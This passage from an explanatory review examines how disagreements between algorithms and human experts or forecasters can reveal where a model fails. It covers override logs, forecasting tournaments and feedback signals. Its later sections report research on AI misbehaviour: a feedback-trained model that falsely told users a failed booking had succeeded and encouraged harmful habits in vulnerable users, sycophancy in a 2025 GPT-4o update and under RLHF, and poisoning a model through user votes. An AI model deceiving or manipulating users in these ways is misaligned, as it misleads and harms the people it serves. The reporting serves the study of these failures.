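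With real data, a computer swaps the decisions in each pair with a probability of 50% and might repeat the whole process 999 times. If ten of the shuffled versions match the outcomes at least as well as the real decisions do, the *p*-value is (10 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1.1%. Pairs in which the doctor made the same decision twice don't affect the result, so the test has trouble detecting expertise in rare decisions. It also needs an outcome for everyone, so it can't be applied directly to bail decisions.

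College advising doesn't have that problem, because every enrolled student gets grades. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied the test at Georgia State University, where software flags at-risk students for advisors. Advisors had logged 20 kinds of action across 3,507 meetings with 424 students. The researchers paired students with similar backgrounds and checked whether each kind of action predicted high grades or enrollment in the next term.

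Five kinds of action passed. Helping with a degree plan predicted high grades, and recommending a schedule predicted that the student would return. Asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about problems with progress toward a degree predicted lower grades. These five kinds made up 67% of all logged actions, the share that the researchers estimate was potentially expert. This is an upper estimate because it includes routine actions of those kinds.

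Passing the test means less here than in the hospital example, because advice can change a student's grades. An advisor's action might predict low grades because the advisor had spotted a struggling student or because the advice did harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that different causal explanations can produce exactly the same data on students, actions and outcomes, so they also read the advisors' notes. The notes supported the idea that advisors had spotted struggling students, most often because the students had missed or never scheduled appointments. One advisor planned a schedule with classrooms close together for a student who couldn't walk far. But the notes also showed that students often asked for help with a schedule. Students who already plan to return are more likely to ask, so recommending a schedule could predict enrollment even if the advisor had no special knowledge.

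The study also has a limitation for mapping where an algorithm fails. The researchers didn't have the software's risk predictions, so they couldn't identify any overrides. They matched students on information from enrollment, such as high-school grades, so an advisor who reacted to last term's poor grades could pass the test, even though an algorithm could easily use those grades too.

### Overrides that depend on capacity and scrutiny

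Override rates can also change when neither the algorithm nor the cases have changed. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) examined homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers can depart from the usual rule for assigning households to shelters or transitional housing. When people moving out freed places in one of these services, caseworkers directed more of their overrides to it. Overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The researchers had to infer the usual rule from the data, so some apparent overrides may only reflect errors in the inferred rule.

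Their mathematical model shows how a limit on overrides can hide an algorithm's mistakes. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. Half of all recommendations are already the best choice, and overriding the other half would improve the outcome by 10 points on average. Saving the override for the second decision is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of at least 5. If overriding the first recommendation would gain only 3 points, the caseworker will follow it despite knowing it is wrong, and the record will show agreement.

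Public scrutiny also affects how often professionals override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct rates changed little, so a drop in overrides before an election doesn't show that the algorithm has improved.

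Recommendations can also change what people decide. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that recommendations change the risk a decision carries for the judge. For example, a judge who followed advice may be easier to defend if something goes wrong. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), incorrect advice from a supposed AI system influenced people's judgments of defendants.

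For these reasons, a professional's agreement with an algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm was right. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing overrides only between cases from the same period and with similar capacity, and by recording the professional's own judgment before showing the recommendation.

### Knowledge that changes no decision

Even when experts do know something the algorithm doesn't, their knowledge may not affect what anyone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, work out when it will. The simplest case has two possible actions. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is sick, *T* the value of treating a sick patient and *L* the value of leaving a healthy one alone, with mistakes worth nothing. Treatment is the better choice when *pT* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

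*p* > *L* / (*L* + *T*).

Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 60%. A radiologist then looks at the X-ray. Half the time she sees signs of disease, which raises the probability to 90%, and half the time she sees none, which lowers it to 30%. Her reading improves the prediction considerably, reducing its expected surprisal from 0.67 to 0.47 nats. Whether it improves the decision depends on the values of *T* and *L*:

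| *T* | *L* | Treat if *p* is above | Model alone (60%) | She sees disease (90%) | She sees none (30%) | Value of her reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Treat | Treat | Don't treat | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 17% | Treat | Treat | Treat | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 83% | Don't treat | Treat | Don't treat | 0.2 |

In the top row, the radiologist's reading matters only when she sees no disease. Treating would then be worth 0.3 and not treating 0.7, so switching to not treating gains 0.4. She sees no disease half the time, so her reading is worth 0.2 on average. Shah and colleagues call the 0.4 the boundary regret, meaning the loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing from the expert. They prove that the value of consulting an expert always equals the expected boundary regret. In the middle row, missing a disease does so much harm that a 30% risk still justifies treatment. Consulting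 the radiologist is therefore worth nothing, even though she knows as much as before.

The researchers demonstrated this with simulated cases in which the human signal reduced surprisal by 0.595 nats but never changed the best action. They also tested it on 500 chest X-rays, using a model and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. On average, a radiologist's reading reduced surprisal by 0.387 nats.

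When correctly treating a sick patient and correctly leaving a healthy one alone had equal value, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision. The correlation, calculated across cases for each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, averaged 0.48. When correctly leaving a healthy patient alone was worth five times as much, the reading never changed the best action in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, about 97% of readings did not change the best action.

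These are estimates, and they depend on accurate probabilities. In a simulated stress test, the researchers multiplied or divided the odds in one set of estimates by about 2.7. In one setting, this made the method find value in about half of the cases where there was none.

Shah and colleagues want hospitals to use scarce expert time where it can change a decision. A developer who wants to know where a model's knowledge ends also needs to see the disagreements that didn't change a decision, and an override log omits these. In the middle row of the table, the radiologist may believe that a patient is probably healthy when the model estimates a 60% chance of disease, yet still order the treatment, so the log records agreement. The developer would learn of the disagreement only by asking her for a probability as well as a decision.

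## Forecasting tournaments between people and AI

Forecasting tournaments record the probabilities that an override log leaves out. People and AI systems predict the same event before anyone knows the outcome, which then shows whose forecast was closer. The selective-labels problem doesn't arise, because the outcome becomes known whatever the participants predicted, and they can seldom influence it. This makes tournaments an unusually clean source of split forecasts, although each question produces only one outcome.

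### Scoring a forecast

In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether the US government would be treating the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on May 1. The answer turned out to be yes. Suppose that a team of bots, which are AI systems that forecast automatically, had put the probability at 60% and a team of people had put it at 75%. (These percentages are invented.)

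The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The bots would score (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and the people (0.75 − 1)² ≈ 0.06.

Metaculus also uses a head-to-head score, based on the probability that each team gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / people's probability).

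The score equals the people's surprisal minus the bots' surprisal, in nats, multiplied by 100. If the bots give "yes" a probability of 60%, the people give it 75%, and the answer is yes, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −22. The minus sign means that the people did better. If the answer is no, the score is 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ +47. Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

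If the teams disagree like this on every question and 75% is always the right probability, the bots lose 22 points three times out of four and gain 47 the rest of the time, for an average of −5. But the score varies by about 30 points from question to question, so it takes about 144 questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. Metaculus's comparisons in mid-2025 and spring 2026 had 93 and 99 questions.

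### Professionals against bots

Wilson (2026) describes the spring comparison in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on Metaculus, answered questions that the bots also answered. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

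| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and its interval is calculated from the *p*-value of 0.935. In Q2 2025, the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was typically about 18% lower than the professionals', in relative terms, and by summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. Either team's true average score could still be several points higher, and the bots' small gain since spring could easily be chance.

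Individual professionals kept more of their lead over the bots. In the summer, four of them beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie is between the professionals and a small group of the strongest bots.

The spring results by answer format are weak evidence of where the bots' competence ends. The bot team scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on 9 multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 27 numeric questions. If scores varied as much within each type as they did overall, all three results are roughly one standard error from zero. Bots also have an advantage on some numeric questions that is unrelated to forecasting skill. If the answer must be a whole number, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers, which is hard to do by clicking on the website. Metaculus reclassifies such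 questions when it discovers the problem.

The professionals made the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This can happen just because one team is more confident. Suppose that professionals say 95% and bots say 90% about events that happen 93% of the time. The professionals score 5 points more than the bots on 93% of the questions and 69 points less on the rest, so the two teams' average scores are almost equal. The share of questions a team wins therefore doesn't show whether it forecasts better.

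### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a larger tournament that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people given that title for outstanding results in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices. The other half are market questions from platforms such as Polymarket, where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability estimate.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The strongest evidence came from a Cassi AI system, which showed no clear difference in accuracy from the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41). On market questions alone, it ranked slightly above them. On data series questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

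Eight days later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast* (2026). It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve their forecasts. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

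The objection is fair, but the Metaculus results make it less important. The spring professionals forecast at the same time as the bots and could discuss the questions with one another, but finished only 1.25 points ahead. In July, Good Judgment could cite Metaculus as evidence of the professionals' large lead, but the spring and summer results have since made that evidence outdated.

Good Judgment also objects that many market questions depend on data more than judgment. Its examples are whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. An AI system that looks up statistics quickly could do well on both without knowing much about how people make decisions.

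### The price in the prompt

The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying human forecasts. ForecastBench's market questions come with a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The institute's earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown, and Good Judgment asks whether today's top systems also mostly repeat the crowd's opinion.

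Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 forecasts on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. These counts use the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the entrants were shown, which was ten days older and less accurate. In a fairer count, on the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) did no better than they would have by submitting the price they were shown.

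Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each had a significant advantage when tested alone. Chance would produce about two such results among the 90 or so entries that might have had no real advantage or disadvantage. But other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so Dominus considers it fair to test them separately.

The institute tested how much its own models depend on the price by running them on the same questions with and without it. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models therefore had almost no information about the questions on their own, and their changes to the price made the forecasts slightly worse.

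If a model sees that the crowd's forecast is 70% and repeats it, the model agrees with people even on subjects it would get wrong by itself, so comparing the two forecasts misses those weaknesses. A developer who wants to use disagreements with people to find where the model's competence ends should therefore hide the crowd's forecast from it.

A close match to the market price still doesn't prove that a system copied it. In one highly ranked entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where most competent forecasters would agree. A model can also reach the same number by reading the same news as the traders. Outside teams don't reveal what their systems saw. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Researchers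 could test for copying directly by giving a system the same question with several different prices and checking whether its forecast changes with the price.

### Votes and policy decisions

Questions about votes and policy decisions are the most useful for testing a model of human behavior. An error in predicting a government's decision comes from wrong assumptions about people or missing facts about their situation, whereas an error in predicting a gasoline price may come from misreading a trend. Neither Metaculus's answer formats nor ForecastBench's two categories separate these two kinds of question.

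People and AI systems have both forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times found that an AI system predicted them about as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters were certain it would happen, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but their certainty improved the Brier score by only 0.0064 compared with a market forecast of 92%, and a single cut can't show that they were justified in being certain.

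Politics was a weak area for AI systems in *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), which compared ten models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet real money on events. The models forecast 150 markets at five points between opening and closing, with and without web search, and never saw the prices. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive value means the model forecast more accurately than the market.

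With web search, all ten models trailed the market in politics, with skill scores from −0.38 to −1.02. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market in sports (+0.29) and macroeconomics (+0.16). Searching made political forecasts worse for seven of the ten models. GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 without search, nearly matching the market, but −0.484 with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that occasional web searches may miss much of the relevant political information. But each category had only 30 markets, and the researchers didn't calculate confidence intervals. Companies have since released stronger models.

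A newer model may have different weaknesses from its predecessor. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, without web search, on 3,000 questions from Polymarket. On the more recent questions, each model's scores varied more across topics than overall scores varied across the four Claude models. Geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best topic, with a Brier score of 0.102, and Opus 4.6's worst, at 0.229. Both scores are for the same 34 questions, and with so few, the reversal could partly be luck.

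Some experienced forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI predicts politics. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, his *Tetlock Among the Machines* reported that models were now close to human performance. At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The standings combine all the Cup's questions, so they don't show whether people or AI did better on the political ones.

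A more direct comparison may come from *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It lists political forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems, but it doesn't score them, and the experts answered only six of the yes-or-no questions. Later forecasters could also use more news, since one AI company made its forecasts on June 16, experts could answer until July 27, and the community figures are from August 11. The page gives the experts' median forecasts both as stated and after a correction for pessimism, so a developer would have to decide which version counts as the human forecast before looking for deviations from it.

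### Disagreement between equally good forecasters

Even when two teams have the same average score, their disagreements carry information. If *a* and *b* are the two teams' probabilities, then

Brier score of the average forecast = average of the two Brier scores − (*a* − *b*)²/4.

If people say 80% and bots say 60%, the average forecast of 70% scores 0.01 better than the two teams do on average, whether or not the event happens. So if two teams with equal scores often disagree, each must be correcting some of the other's errors. Adding a forecaster who disagrees doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, because the new forecaster may be wrong. The calculation also doesn't show which team is right about which kind of question.

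Lee and colleagues took the cases where Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points and grouped them by market price. The table leaves out prices of 10–30% and 70–90%, for which they report a skill score of −0.188 but no win rate.

| Market price | Claude's skill score, all forecasts | Strong disagreements | Share that Claude won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | +0.301 | 68 | 80.9% |
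| 30–40% or 60–70% | +0.074 | 52 | 65.4% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | −0.692 | 81 | 19.8% |

Disagreement with the crowd works well as an alarm for model failure where the crowd is nearly certain. Claude did worse than the market in about four out of five of those disagreements. Where the crowd was undecided, about four out of five alarms were false. Claude's skill score also varied with timing, from +0.167 just after markets opened to −0.829 just before they closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few traders, while later ones include much more information.

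The bottom row also suggests that Claude might have been right to doubt nearly certain markets, even though it moved much too far from their prices. If a win means being closer to the outcome, Claude could win such a disagreement only if the unlikely outcome happened. If the prices had been accurate, this would have happened less than 10% of the time, but it happened 19.8% of the time. The evidence is thin because up to five forecasts come from the same market, so the 68 disagreements in the top row could come from as few as 14 markets.

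For each of the ten models, the size of the model's error correlated with the size of the market's error, with coefficients from 0.19 to 0.41. Models and traders therefore tended to fail on different questions. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation but was also one of the least accurate models, so unusual errors don't make a forecaster useful.

### Errors that AI forecasters share

Comparing a model with other AI systems may be cheaper than comparing it with people, but it reveals the model's failures only if the systems make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions without web search. The models' errors, measured as the predicted probability minus the outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

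Correlated errors limit what a second or third opinion adds. If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

3 / (1 + 2*r*)

independent forecasters would. For *r* = 0.77 this is about 1.2 forecasters, and for *r* = 0.2 it is about 2.1. When three such models agree with one another and disagree with an expert, they should count as little more than one opinion.

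The figure of 0.77 doesn't prove that the models share specific false beliefs, though. Both errors in a pair include the same outcome, which by itself makes them similar. If two forecasters know nothing and their guesses vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors will correlate about 0.96 when half of the events happen. All three models gave too much probability to "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

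Li and colleagues found that the correlation between models' squared errors rose from 0.42 for events before 2025 to 0.62 for events after June 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data of most of the models. The increase was mainly among the Claude models, which tended to hedge in the same way when they couldn't recall the answer.

A crowd of models doesn't necessarily have the knowledge of a human crowd. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On the main set of 208, the market's final prices had a Brier score of 0.098, where lower is better, compared with 0.266 for the models' average forecast. Part of that gap arose because traders could follow the news until the end, while the models couldn't search the web. But the models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the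 market's when Douven used the market price from each model's training cutoff.

Douven also trained a program to combine the 15 forecasts and tested it on 94 questions from after every model's cutoff. The program gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' than to models that were accurate. Its Brier score of 0.241 was much better than the simple average's 0.313, but barely better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Because the models' forecasts carried so little information about these questions, the result may not apply to stronger systems that can search.

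Human forecasts are most valuable where all the models fail together, but they lose this value if people take their forecasts from the same models. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The Metaculus community did move toward what the models would later predict, but both being closer to the truth explained this shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Before ChatGPT, human errors also varied across topics in a similar way to the models' errors, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. This is weak evidence because there were only five topics, but such shared biases would cause failures that comparing people with models can't reveal.

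### Playing to win

A tournament forecast is evidence about what a system or person believes only if stating that belief is the best strategy. Brier scores reward honesty when everyone is paid according to their score. A prize for first place undermines this incentive, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*.

Suppose two people compete to give the closer forecast on one question. The first believes the event has a probability of 80% and expects her rival to say 90%. If she answers honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely, so she has a better chance of winning if she says 91%. An observer might mistake the extra 11 points for confidence.

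Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. His entry therefore reflected his expectations about the other contestants as well as the games.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts earn a higher chance of the prize. A simple version for two people gives each a chance of

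½ × (1 + rival's Brier score − own Brier score).

In the example, the first forecaster believes she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 80%, and a 49.9% chance if she reports 91%. Honesty is now slightly better, but with only one question the prize is awarded almost at random. Another version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, this version will almost certainly select the best forecaster.

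Other incentives affect which questions people answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, show that a forecaster with a good average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions to protect it. If the forecaster's average is 0.09, answering a question with a true probability of 30% will make it worse in expectation, because even a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If forecasters follow this incentive, the data will lack their disagreements with a model on uncertain questions, where the TimeSeek results suggest a model might do well.

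Scoring systems that reward the number of forecasts encourage copying. In a 2021 discussion of Metaculus's scoring, Lawsen and Sempere reported that one of them, a top-50 forecaster, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median on every question. People can therefore create false agreement, as AI systems can when the prompt includes a price. Tournaments that reward relative accuracy also discourage participants from sharing what they know. Most forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open came without an explanation. An explanation would have helped a developer understand why a person disagreed with a model.

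Participants can also gain an advantage from extra accounts or entries. Sempere and Lawsen warn that where scores depend on other participants' accuracy, one person could make bad forecasts from fake accounts to improve the relative score of their main account. Even honest teams benefit from several entries. If ten equally skilled entries compete with independent luck and one team owns three of them, that team has a 30% chance of first place, compared with 10% for a rival with one entry. A team that cares only about winning could also make bold forecasts in one direction with one entry and in the opposite direction with another.

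Several AI companies submit multiple entries. In July 2026, Torchcast held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, and Preseen had two of the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring tournament. Teams have good reasons to test different designs, so multiple entries don't show an intention to exploit luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, however, one survey respondent notes that with enough evaluations, some AI entry will eventually pass the human benchmark by chance. Organizers can reduce the risk of a lucky win by having each team name its main entry before the questions open, then testing the winner again on new questions.

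## How the signal can be manipulated

Contestants can distort the results of a forecasting tournament by playing to win. In everyday use of AI systems, users, developers and the training process can distort the record of deviations, often unintentionally. Some distortions create false alarms by adding deviations, and others create misses by removing them.

### False corrections from users

Suppose 400 people each ask a chatbot about a vaccine and 20 object to the answer. Someone who wants the chatbot to look unreliable on vaccines then opens five accounts and holds 20 conversations from each, objecting every time. The share of conversations with an objection rises from 5% to 24% (120 of 500), although the answers are as good as before. Training the model on these objections could make it worse, but a developer who first checks some of them against medical evidence will see that most are false.

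*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one ordinary user could change a model in this way. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but couldn't write the answers or see the training data. The attacker voted for answers that contained a chosen falsehood. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback.

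In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

Large amounts of honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose fake financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% without any poisoned votes. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share of the total.

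Open-ended answers were much harder to change. At the usual amounts of poisoning, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after the standard 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing habit is easier than teaching it a new concept. They tested only open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that block such votes.

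### Training a model to avoid complaints

If we ignore false complaints, the complaint rate is the model's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that users report. If a model fails in 10% of conversations and users report half of those failures, the complaint rate is 5%. Training can lower this to 2.5% by halving the failures or by making users half as likely to report them, and the complaint log would look the same in both cases.

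Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

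In another task, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging the habit. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (inappropriately flattering or agreeing with users). The researchers acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in general, but consider it plausible for a small minority.

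In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company initially assessed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, so the votes were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

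Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of votes that the training had rewarded. OpenAI's release process also had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company said it would add one.

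In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured a similar effect in a live experiment. They trained versions of a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a message. The version with the strongest training received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the training rewarded the chatbot for ending conversations, which also gives users fewer chances to correct it.

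*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up votes are unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often don't vote on a clarifying question but do vote on the final answer, so training on predicted votes would make the chatbot less likely to ask what the user meant. The developers now use these predictions only to help rank candidate answers for training.

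### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which predicts human preferences. In a simplified version of their analysis, let *p* be the share of answers that agree with a user's false belief before training, *k* the advantage that the reward gives to agreement, and β the strength of the training. The share after training is

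*pk*^β / (*pk*^β + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 20% and *k* is 1.5, agreement rises to 27% when β is 1, 36% when β is 2 and 56% when β is 4. If *k* is below 1, the reward favors correcting the user, and stronger training reduces agreement.

The researchers tested several public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than correct ones. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement received the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

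They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested the exact method in training. The method also requires software that reliably recognizes agreement with a false belief, and training could exploit its mistakes.

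People don't always prefer flattery, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative only slightly more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

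On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points on the public website Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which was collected from annotators in five countries. The two collections also used different questions and instructions, so differences between the people may not fully explain the gap. These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' findings, because a preference that is weak on average can still be strong on some questions, and training then amplifies it.

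User profiles can cause sycophancy, as feedback can. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. If complaints fall after a company gives its chatbot a memory, the chatbot may understand its users better or may just agree with them more.

### Predictions that change people

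A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The prediction can then look accurate even if the borrower would have repaid a cheaper loan. A prediction can also make itself false. The route forecast in the first section does this by causing a traffic jam, and a disease forecast in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) does it by prompting drastic public health measures.

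Suppose that a video site predicts that 80% of a group of viewers will choose a crime drama over a documentary. When the site gives both equal space, only 60% do. The expected squared error, calculated as in the second section, is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. The site then starts to give crime dramas more space the higher its prediction *q*, and the share of viewers who choose them becomes

0.6 + 0.3(*q* − 0.5).

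With the site's prediction *q* still at 80%, the share rises to 69% and the error falls to 0.226. The error fell because the viewers' choices moved toward the prediction, not because the site's model of them improved.

The same formula gives the result of other predictions:

| Predicted share | Actual share | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |
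| 80% | 69% | 0.226 |

A prediction of 60% correctly describes what viewers choose when both options have equal space, but it has the largest error in the table. The 64.3% prediction is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the resulting data would produce the same prediction. As Perdomo notes, the data that such a model generates can't show that another model would be better. Predicting 75% gives the lowest error, even though it is 7.5 points too high, because the prediction pushes viewers toward a more predictable choice. A company that cared only about reducing deviations would therefore prefer the 75% prediction.

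This example adapts one about a biased coin in *Performative Prediction* and uses invented numbers. Stability can be an even worse guide than it is here. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that search for a stable model find the one with the largest error.

The video site can measure its influence by giving a random group of viewers equal space for both options from the beginning. If 60% of this group choose crime dramas and 69% of the other viewers do, the site's layout has caused the difference. Starting the comparison later might not work, because months of crime dramas could have changed viewers' tastes enough that they would keep choosing them on any layout. The drawback is that the random group gets less personalized recommendations.

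### Deviations that developers remove

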